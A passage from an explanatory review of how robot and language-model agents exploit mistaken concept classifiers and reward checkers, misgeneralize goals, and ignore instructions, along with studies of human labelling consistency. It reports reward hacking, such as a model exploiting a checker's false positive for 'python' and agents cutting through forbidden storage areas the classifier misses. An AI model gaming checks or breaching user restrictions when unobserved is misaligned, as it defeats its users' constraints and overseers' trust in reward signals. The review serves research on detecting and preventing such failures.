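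This makes it possible to predict exploitation before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The researchers' predictions were correct in all nine studies in which they retrained the whole policy, although they made two of those predictions after training.

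The drawer result carried over to a physical robot. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The researchers then had the simulator return every object the instruction did not name to its original place before Robometer scored the images. Policies trained with this change opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The method requires a simulator for training, and someone has to know which objects the instruction names.

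RoboReward, an older reward model, shares this weakness with Robometer. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the newer model, reports that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object. No single user taught either model, but both gave false positives that the agent could easily reach.

Reachability matters because a classifier has many false positives that no agent will find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews similar failures in language models that earn reward when an automatic checker accepts their answers. In one experiment, the checker had a false positive for "python", and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the false positive was for answers that opened with "Certainly", performance levelled off at 64.3%. A false positive that worked only half the time gave the model too little advantage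 to exploit.

A classifier can also become wrong because the surroundings change. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept retraining its success classifier using successes that a person confirmed while the robot was learning. Every image without a confirmation counted as a provisional no. The classifier's own outputs never became yes labels, so it could not reinforce its own false positives. The robot earned a reward without human confirmation only if the classifier's probability of success exceeded 95% for two images in a row.

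In a candy-pushing task, the researchers changed the scene twice during training. By the end, a classifier that was never updated agreed with the human confirmations about 46% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The updated classifier agreed about 96% of the time. These figures come from a single run and include images that may have been used in training, so they do not measure the classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar scenes.

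### Agents that avoid a concept

All these remedies target false positives, which attract an agent seeking a concept. The ladder agent is trying to avoid a concept, so false negatives attract it instead.

| | Classifier outputs yes, user would say no | Classifier outputs no, user would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent seeks the concept | It earns reward without succeeding, so training draws it there | It gets no reward for a real success and may learn more slowly |
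| Agent avoids the concept | It takes a detour or gives up on the task | It pays no penalty in a forbidden state, so training draws it there if the state is useful |

The condition at the end matters because an agent has no reason to enter a storage area that contains nothing it needs, whatever the classifier outputs there. In the ladder game, the two-point bonus provides a reason. An undetected trip through the storage area earns 3 points and the permitted route earns 1, so under the formula Luo and colleagues use, undetected trips should become more common relative to permitted ones.

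The query rule from Singh and colleagues would not reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose a household robot has started cutting through a dark storeroom that its classifier rates as 2% likely to be storage, and it also passes a corridor rated at 40%. The rule selects the state with the highest rating, so the user always sees the corridor and never the storeroom.

Asking the user about states that the classifier labels as negative is inefficient because the concept is rare. Suppose the robot visits 10,000 states. The classifier labels 100 as storage, 50 of them wrongly, and 9,900 as not storage, also with 50 mistakes. A question about a randomly chosen state has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake in the first group and a 0.5% chance in the second. Even 75 such questions about the second group would have only a 32% chance of exposing a mistake.

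Random questions are more likely to include a storeroom state once the robot is exploiting the mistake, because it then enters the storeroom on every trip. If four of the 30 states on its route are in the storeroom, ten random questions about the route have a 76% chance of including at least one. By then, though, the robot has repeatedly done what its user ruled out. PRESCA could not benefit from these better odds, because it asks all its questions before the agent trains with the penalty.

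PRESCA's causal link could catch some of these mistakes without asking the user more questions. If the agent picks up the broken ladder just after the classifier outputs a no, the classifier must be wrong. The system uses this link only to collect seeds, but the same test would work throughout training. It would catch every trip that the classifier missed and that earned the two-point bonus, but not trips where the agent merely used the storage area as a shortcut.

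The default label for unreviewed states also has to change. Zhang and colleagues label an image negative unless a person confirms success, which is cautious for a robot that seeks success. For a robot that avoids storage areas, the same default would turn every violation the user missed into a training example of permitted behaviour.

**Asking about unfamiliar behaviour.** *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a query rule for agents that must avoid unsafe states. The rule selects stretches of behaviour that contain enough states unlike any the evaluator has reviewed, regardless of the classifier's ratings. The evaluator, a person or a program, divides each stretch into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

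The agent then has to work out which states were responsible. Let g be how often a state appears in safe segments and b how often it appears in unsafe ones. The ideal classifier in the paper's analysis estimates the probability that the state is safe as g/(g + b), and treats the state as unsafe if the estimate is below one half. An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero and the classifier always gets it right. A safe corridor outside a storeroom might appear in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones, which gives an estimate of 0.4 and a false alarm. All the errors are therefore false alarms, which only slow down an agent that avoids the flagged states. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe according to the learned classifier is actually safe.

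The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state. For a state that appears in no segment, the formula gives 0/0, and in practice a neural network has to extrapolate. The query rule is meant to find such states, but it identifies new states by a short code that similar states share. If a dark storeroom has the same code as a dark corridor that the evaluator has already reviewed, the rule will not count it as new.

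In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) present a method that also learns a penalty for unsafe behaviour. It first selects critical states, then chooses the form of feedback that should be most informative, given the effort it takes and how likely the person is to provide it. They tested the method only in simulation.

**Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe.** An agent can also avoid states it cannot judge. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied filters that check a robot's next action and replace it if it seems likely to lead to failure. A network called a *world model* predicts what will happen next, and a classifier recognises failures in those predictions.

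False noes can arise here even if the classifier is good, because the world model may give it a wrong prediction to judge. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. When asked what would happen if the car drove in, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place, so the classifier had no failure to recognise.

Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next state and measured how much their predictions differed. If the difference exceeds a threshold, their filter treats the action as a failure. They set the threshold using held-out recordings so that familiar behaviour would rarely exceed it. In a simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without losing the top one. The table shows results over 1,000 starting positions.

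| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

A filter that treated anything unfamiliar as unsafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. A version that also reacted to ordinary randomness in the outcome lowered failures slightly further, to 18%, and left 28% of attempts unfinished.

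The remaining failures occur partly because a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar and the networks agree, a limit that Seo and colleagues acknowledge. A storeroom that looks like an ordinary corridor could therefore pass the filter, and the robot would enter it without triggering a penalty or a question to its user.

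## Agents whose concepts are implicit in their behaviour

When a concept classifier mistakes a dark storeroom for a corridor, someone can show it the storeroom, read its answer and correct it. Many agents have no separate concept classifier. Their designers use rewards or recorded demonstrations to train one network that turns images, and sometimes an instruction, into actions. If such an agent has learned anything like "storage area", the concept exists only in how its actions depend on its inputs.

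To find out what the agent has learned, a researcher has to separate cues that occurred together in training and watch what the agent does. If the ladder agent avoids a green patch with no ladder on it but walks up to a broken ladder elsewhere, it has probably learned to avoid the patch. Behaviour is weaker evidence than a classifier's answer, because an action depends on both the concept and how the policy uses it. An agent that enters the storage area may not have recognised it, or may have recognised it and gone in anyway.

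### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated cues that had coincided during training in several video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

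In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. Unlike classifier exploitation, this can happen even when the reward is correct in every state.

The agent had learned to pay some attention to the coin, since it missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area around that corner.

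In a third game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Apart from that last mistake, the agent may have distinguished keys from chests well and valued keys too highly, in which case more labelled examples of keys would not correct the problem.

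Sometimes the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow thing" and "diagonal line" both fit every reward it had received, so one is wrong only if the designer intended the other.

Parts of one agent can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The actor had apparently learned "go right", and the critic "be at the wall".

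In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reward-trained agents and added the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of ability. They attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour performs some task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. Langosco and colleagues instead compare how probable the agent's path would be for a goal-seeking agent and for an arbitrary policy. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, their definition also requires low reward but doesn't specify how low, so borderline cases remain a matter of judgement.

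An agent's success can create the unfamiliar states. In one game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced states without monsters and did not make this mistake.

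Examples can outweigh instructions in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. The prompt also told it to answer once all the values were known. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it replied "What's 6?" instead of giving the answer.

### Training on levels chosen for high regret

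Adding levels with a misplaced coin works if the designer already suspects that the agent has confused the coin with the end of the level. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that look for such levels automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is ideal for the unintended goal can do badly at the intended one.

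Even if training includes distinguishing levels, they may be too rare to have enough influence on what the agent learns. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A policy that handles every other level perfectly but pursues the wrong goal in the distinguishing ones loses at most 0.001 of average reward. If training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it can accept this one. After training, the agent may meet distinguishing levels all the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an acceptable policy with this flaw exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the accepted shortfall in reward. Whether training finds it depends on the method's inductive bias.

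Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible result in a level and the agent's result:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the average reward of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses levels to make regret as large as possible, and the agent trains to make it small. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in all of them. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, however common the level becomes after training.

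The experiments used three grid games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels failed until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. In the corner game, all of these methods still worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing.

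The strongest version also edited stored levels to make similar ones, and it used a program that solved each level to find the best possible score. It worked in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the original set had no distinguishing levels, the editing method could succeed only if its edits could create them.

A solver of this kind is rarely available. Without one, the method treated the highest score the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible score. That estimate was poor in the keys game, because an agent seldom gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce. If the agent's best score is no better than its usual one, its estimated regret is zero, however badly it plays. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

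Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. A reward based on a user's concept classifier may be wrong there. If the classifier fails to recognise an emptied storeroom, a robot that cuts through it has a calculated regret of zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that level.

### The cue behind good play in Pong

Researchers can also build the agent so that its decisions pass through named concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this for nine Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, take a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, calculate relations such as distances and speeds, and then choose an action with a decision tree that a person can read.

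In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the tree showed that the agent relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball had a correlation above 99%. The ball's image also flickers, which may have made the opponent a more dependable cue.

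Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the normal game. Importance maps, a form of saliency map, had not revealed this weakness. For the deep networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

To correct the SCoBots, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Deletion worked because the agents could win without knowing the opponent's position, by playing steep shots that are hard to return. Deletion would not work for a cue that is misleading in some states but necessary in others.

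The SCoBots received the ball's position, read almost perfectly from the game's memory, but did not use it, so better recognition of the ball would not have helped them. A household robot has to identify objects from camera images, and it could either misidentify an object or identify it correctly and not use that information. Its user would need to know which mistake had occurred.

### Moving the object or changing the instruction

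The same question arises for *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. Many tests of these models use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks.

Suppose a robot practised picking up butter in a scene where the butter always stood at the left. The soup was also in that scene, but the robot practised picking it up in another scene, where the soup stood at the back. A researcher can then move the butter in the first scene, or leave that scene unchanged and ask for the soup.

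| What determines where the arm goes | Butter moved, butter requested | Scene unchanged, soup requested |
|---|---|---|
| The named object in view | Butter's new place | Soup's current place |
| The scene | Left, where the butter was | Left, to the butter |
| A place remembered with the word | Left, where the butter was | Back, where the soup stood in training |

Moving the butter exposes a robot that is not looking for it, but only the changed instruction can distinguish the two mistaken strategies.

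Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran both tests on six models. The table shows each model's task completion rate, in percent. The rates for the original tasks are averages over four groups of tasks, and the other rates are averages over three.

| Model | Original tasks | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
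| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

The researchers recorded where each robot arm first closed its gripper. After they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. π0.5 usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. When the researchers changed the instruction instead, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been in training, and π0.5 usually did too.

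Physical robots make similar mistakes. Jiang and colleagues repeated their changed-instruction test in six real scenes, with π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. Robots running π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. With GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied what robots do when they fail by classifying 381 trials of π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes. The robot repeated the original task's movement in 52% of trials, performed another task from its training in 15%, and followed the altered task, at least approximately, in 27%. Only 4% had no coherent movement.

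These robots used vision to guide the arm, but they reached for the wrong object. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and then shifted the one that now stood in the requested object's old place. The arm followed the shifted object every time, so the robots were not replaying fixed coordinates.

### Missing, overruled or used as a cue for a memory

A robot may reach for the wrong object because its internal activity does not encode the requested word. The robot may also encode the word but not use it to control the arm, or it may use the word to recall a movement from training.

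Jiang and colleagues could recover the requested object from the internal activity of two models, which is evidence that at least those two were not missing the word. But the researchers took that activity from the positions of the instruction's own words, so their result shows that the models retained the word "butter", not that they could find the butter in an image.

Zhang and colleagues tested for that link by measuring how much attention an object's name directed to each part of the image. In PaliGemma, the pretrained model from which π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 descend, this attention followed an object when the researchers moved it. It still did in π0.5, where the share of attention on a wine bottle rose from 0% to 30% when they moved the bottle. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this behaviour during general robot training, before their training on LIBERO. These two models are the best evidence of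 a misunderstood word, since the name no longer directs their attention to the object.

In π0.5, the word still picked out most objects, but the arm usually went elsewhere. Attention alone does not show why, so Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. In one, the words affect how the model processes the image, which then affects the action, and in the other, the words affect the action directly. After excluding reaches that a remembered location could explain, the researchers counted 29 successes in 200 trials with moved objects.

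| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The link between word and object was therefore already influencing the arm, but the direct route was directing it towards the old place. In the original scenes, the arm still succeeded in 199 of 200 reaches when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a test on familiar scenes cannot reveal the conflict.

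Strengthening the route through the image and removing the direct one, without any retraining, raised the number of trials in which the robot reached the moved milk from 0 to 46 out of 50. The change also helped with soup and butter, but not with barbecue sauce, whose name had drawn little attention to the right bottle even before the change. A single model can therefore link some words to the right objects without using those links to act, while linking other words only weakly.

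Chen and colleagues tested whether words trigger remembered tasks. They took 45 trials in which a changed instruction had led the robot model π0.5 to perform some other task from its training. For each trial, they compared the model's internal state under the changed instruction with its state under the instructions for ten training tasks in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the task the robot went on to perform. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

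They also replaced the internal state throughout each trial with one from a different task. The arm finished nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the 200 controls. This shows that the state influences the choice of target, but the word alone may not be responsible, because the substituted state also contained information from the other task's image.

### Where the explanations conflict

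*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) argues that training data pair scenes with tasks so regularly that a model acts on the scene and disregards an unusual instruction. The paper's remedy strengthens the effect of the instruction. Chen and colleagues object that the model does not simply ignore language, since changing the instruction can make the robot perform a different familiar task.

Zhang and colleagues tried the remedy on π0.5, and the results support both sides. On the benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language*, which changes only the instruction and not the scene, the robot reached for the right object 24.7% of the time, up from 17.7%. When objects were moved, the average fell slightly. The robot reached for a moved can of soup only 5 times out of 50, down from 21, and mostly went to the butter in the soup's old place, because strengthening the whole instruction had also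 strengthened the memory of the soup's location attached to it.

The papers' findings on π0.5 also differ. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly always went for the scene's original object, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually went to where the requested object used to be. The layouts may explain part of the difference. If the original object stands where the requested one used to be, both strategies lead to the same object, and a test that records only which object the robot approaches cannot distinguish them.

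The attention results of Jiang and colleagues also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because of the objects each group chose. Jiang and colleagues illustrated misplaced attention by changing "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", and barbecue sauce is the item whose name π0.5 handled badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Most of the results fit the explanation that a model relies on whichever cue was enough to identify the task in its training data. The ten tasks in one LIBERO group share the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced those instructions with unrelated sentences, the success rates of four models fell from 97–98% to 4–12%. In another group, where the layout identifies the task, success rates after the same change were still 49–87%.

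Chen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to demonstrations in which each instruction nearly always came with the same movement. A robot can fit such demonstrations without learning to locate the named object. Training on 100% rather than 25% of the original set did not solve the problem, but retraining on scenes where the same words require different movements reduced the failures. The internal findings still add to this explanation, because π0 and π0.5 trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet only π0.5 could still connect most names to moved objects.

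A word can also affect a movement without being understood. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions and measured the effect on the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predicted. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a large effect. Naming an object that was not in the scene had a small effect, and in GR00T it was about as small as the effect of using a synonym. They compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they measured whether the words changed the movement, not whether the new movement was correct. Their fast estimates agreed closely with direct interventions in GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09), so the finer details for π0.5 are unreliable.

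### Instructions about how to do a task

A user who says "bring the ladder without going through the storage area" is restricting how the agent does its task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested instructions of this type on five models. They collected failed attempts at simulated tasks and had another AI model write a correction for each, such as moving the gripper further left. They then repeated the attempts with the correction, with its opposite, or with no correction and a new random seed.

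| Models | Failed attempts | New seed | Correction | Opposite of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison with a new seed puts the corrections at a disadvantage, because they were tested with the same random seed that had already failed. The comparison with the opposite advice is fairer, and the difference was not statistically clear for any of the five models. Bad advice is unlikely to be the main reason, since 44 of the 50 corrections that the researchers checked matched the actual failure.

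Park and colleagues suspect that the models learn to treat language as a label for the task, because each demonstration has a single instruction that stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries. After they retrained the models with an added sentence describing each stage of the movement, the arm moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of trials, compared with about 53% for models trained on the original instructions (chance is 50%). The added sentences changed both the timing and the content of the language, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

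Wulff and Cangelosi had found these models highly sensitive to directions, but their test reversed words already in a familiar instruction. Park and colleagues added new advice to the end of one. A model could react strongly to a change in the familiar phrase without being able to carry out the new advice.

The hardest test by Park and colleagues resembles the storage area. A transparent barrier, invisible to the robot's camera, blocked one side of a carrot, so only the instruction indicated which side to approach from. Some robots moved the carrot, but every successful attempt passed over the barrier, even after the retraining. The added training sentences had rarely mentioned which side of an object to approach, so the models may not have understood the phrase. They could also have understood it but not used it, which would have produced the same path.

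## Studies of the people who supply the labels

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer in advance. A simulated user told PRESCA where the storage area was, and Park and colleagues knew which side of the carrot the barrier blocked. A real person may not have an answer for an unusual state, or may answer differently a month later. This makes it hard to tell a classifier's mistakes from changes in the user's judgment.

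### How often people change their own labels

*Concept evolution* is change in a person's understanding of a concept as they see more examples. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, introduced the term and tested how common the change is. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that on average the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so the average expert changed about 37 labels.

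For six of the nine experts, the label changes went significantly more often in one direction than the other, which suggests that those experts had moved the boundary of the concept. Careless errors could produce the same amount of inconsistency if each expert mislabelled about 10% of the pages at random in each session, but they would change yes to no about as often as no to yes. A classifier that had learned a typical expert's first set of labels perfectly would have matched only about 82% of the second set.

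Other studies have found similar rates. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Its review of earlier work found that researchers in the field rarely report this figure. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label rhetorical contrasts in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats. The two gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats. One annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like ordinary hesitation. The other's standard seems to have shifted between sittings, because their share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but stayed level within each batch.

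Some of this change may be improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) treats labelling as a way of learning, in which people get better at making a distinction by applying it. If so, a user's last hundred labels could reflect what they mean better than their first hundred, and a classifier trained on all the labels would learn a mixture of the earlier and later usage.

The classifier can also influence the user. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes music students who trained a program to turn gestures into sounds. Some students changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. Rising agreement between a user and a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned what the user originally meant. In another study the paper describes, a robot asked its teachers a constant stream of questions, and some of them said they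 began to "lose track of what they were teaching".

### Structured labelling

An ordinary labelling tool offers only yes and no. Someone sorting pictures of cats who comes across a lion has to choose one, and may have forgotten the choice by the time another lion appears.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed *structured labelling*, in which the user can form and name groups inside each box. The lion goes into a group tagged "lions", which the user can later move, merge or split. Moving the group from yes to no changes the label of every lion in it. A second version of the tool suggests a group for each new item and shows similar items to help the user decide. Amershi reports that people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to the ordinary tool.

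The groups also preserve information that a list of yes-or-no labels loses. If the user of the household robot puts the hall alcove in a "no" group tagged "places where parcels pile up", a designer can see that the user made a decision there and can ask about that group again. But structured labelling cannot reveal a borderline state that the user never sees. Consistency is also worth less if the user's first decision was arbitrary, because the tool makes that decision easy to repeat.

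### One user's labels against a crowd's

In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) asked 14 volunteers to each build an image classifier for a different concept. Each volunteer typed phrases for what the concept included and excluded, and the system retrieved matching images. The volunteer labelled 100 images, and the system trained a small network on the labels. In each of five further rounds, the volunteer labelled 100 images on which the network was least certain. The whole process took about 24 minutes, and a typical label took 1.7 seconds.

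One volunteer labeling the concept "stop sign" had self-driving cars in mind and counted only real signs in traffic. The volunteer included signs on buses and in construction workers' hands but excluded drawings, stickers and posters of stop signs. Most people would probably call the poster a stop sign, so a classifier that followed common usage would mislabel every such poster for this user.

The researchers then had crowd workers label images for the same concepts. The workers read instructions from the volunteers describing the difficult cases, and a majority vote among three workers decided each label. On the seven hardest concepts, classifiers trained on 600 labels from the volunteer did better than those trained on 3,000 labels from the crowd. On some easier concepts, such as hair colouring, the classifiers trained on the larger set of crowd labels did better. The volunteers apparently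 could not convey everything they meant in written instructions, and on the hardest concepts, more labels from other people did not compensate for this.

Stretcu and colleagues measured a concept's difficulty by how badly a pretrained model did when given only the concept's name. Their hard group includes "gourmet tuna", which people could easily disagree about, but also "astronaut" and "block tower", which seem less likely to cause disagreement. The advantage of the volunteers' labels may therefore have causes other than what each volunteer personally meant by the concept, such as more careful labeling.

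The test images are also a poor guide to rare states. Most of the concepts applied to fewer than 0.1% of the available images, so the researchers divided the images into ten bands by classifier score and took 20 from each band for every classifier. Nearly all images fall in the lowest band. If a few thousand images that showed the concept were wrongly scored near zero, a sample of 20 would almost certainly miss them. These false negatives are the mistakes that matter most for an agent that has to avoid a concept.

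### A search for borderline cases

Agile Modeling assumes that users know what they mean before they start, but Wang and colleagues designed Agile Deliberation for users who do not. They studied 20 definitions written by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. The moderators found it fairly easy to draft a definition but hard to find images that tested it. One useful image for the concept "beautiful images" showed an industrial site that had become a park, a case the draft did not address.

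Agile Deliberation has two stages. In *concept scoping*, a language model divides the concept into at most three parts. "Before and after achievements", for example, becomes a before-and-after layout and an achievement. For each part, the model suggests narrower categories that might belong inside or outside the concept, and the user looks at sample images and decides whether each category belongs. For "healthy food", the suggestions included smoothies, raw ingredients, and scenes of people cooking where the food is not the main subject.

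The second stage, *concept iteration*, repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes search phrases for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing, and a search engine retrieves 50 to 100 images for each phrase.
2. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by appearance. It favours groups that have produced useful corrections, while still trying groups it has seldom shown.
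3. Another model describes in one sentence what makes each image doubtful. The system selects images with similar descriptions, so that each batch raises a single question.
4. The user labels the batch, sees the classifier's answers and reasons, and explains any disagreement. One such comment was that a salad had too much cream but a light drizzle would be acceptable.
5. A language model drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best fits all the labels so far, including early labels that the user might now reject.

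The finished definition serves as the classifier, because a vision-language model judges each image against it. Agile Modeling searches for images with a predicted probability near 0.5, but Wang and colleagues do not, partly because a model that follows written instructions has no trained boundary to measure distance from, and its stated confidence often does not match human uncertainty.

Nine people without moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions, one with Agile Deliberation and one with a manual alternative. The concepts they defined were healthy food and "paid to play", clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. In the manual sessions, they looked for borderline images with a search engine and edited the definitions themselves. After working on a definition for about 45 minutes, each person labelled 200 test images.

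The researchers compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of the classifier's yes answers that the user agrees with, and *recall*, the share of the user's yes cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier that labels everything positive has perfect recall but usually poor precision, which keeps its F1 low. The table compares each group's definitions with two automatic baselines. One gives the model only the concept's short description, and the other, Modeling Collaborator, has a language model expand that description without the user's input.

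| Concept and group | Short description | Automatic expansion | Definition the user worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Agile Deliberation scored 11 points higher than the short description for "paid to play" and 10 points higher for "healthy food". It scored 6 and 8 points higher than automatic expansion on the same two concepts. These gains support the main claim that a language model cannot fill in a user's meaning without asking.

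The comparison with manual work is much weaker. Different people used each system, because defining a concept once would have settled a person's view of it. On "healthy food", the manual group's meaning happened to be close to the model's own (a score of 0.82), which left little to improve. On "paid to play", the gains were 11 and 8 points, and each system had only nine sessions across the two concepts. When the researchers gave the "paid to play" definitions to two other models, the manual group gained more, with 15 points against 6 on one model and 12 against 10 on the other.

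Participants found Agile Deliberation less stressful, and all of them preferred it. In the manual sessions, each participant tried about seven searches and often kept to one kind of doubtful case. One explained, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

A classifier with a higher F1 can still be worse for an agent's user. On "healthy food", Agile Deliberation raised precision from 0.33 to 0.44 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.84, so the classifier missed 16% of the cases the user labeled yes, up from 1%. On "paid to play", the share missed rose from 20% to 37%. Someone filtering images may accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. But a robot that must keep out of storage areas would treat more of them as allowed if its definition were revised in the same way.

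### Questions that a model does not ask

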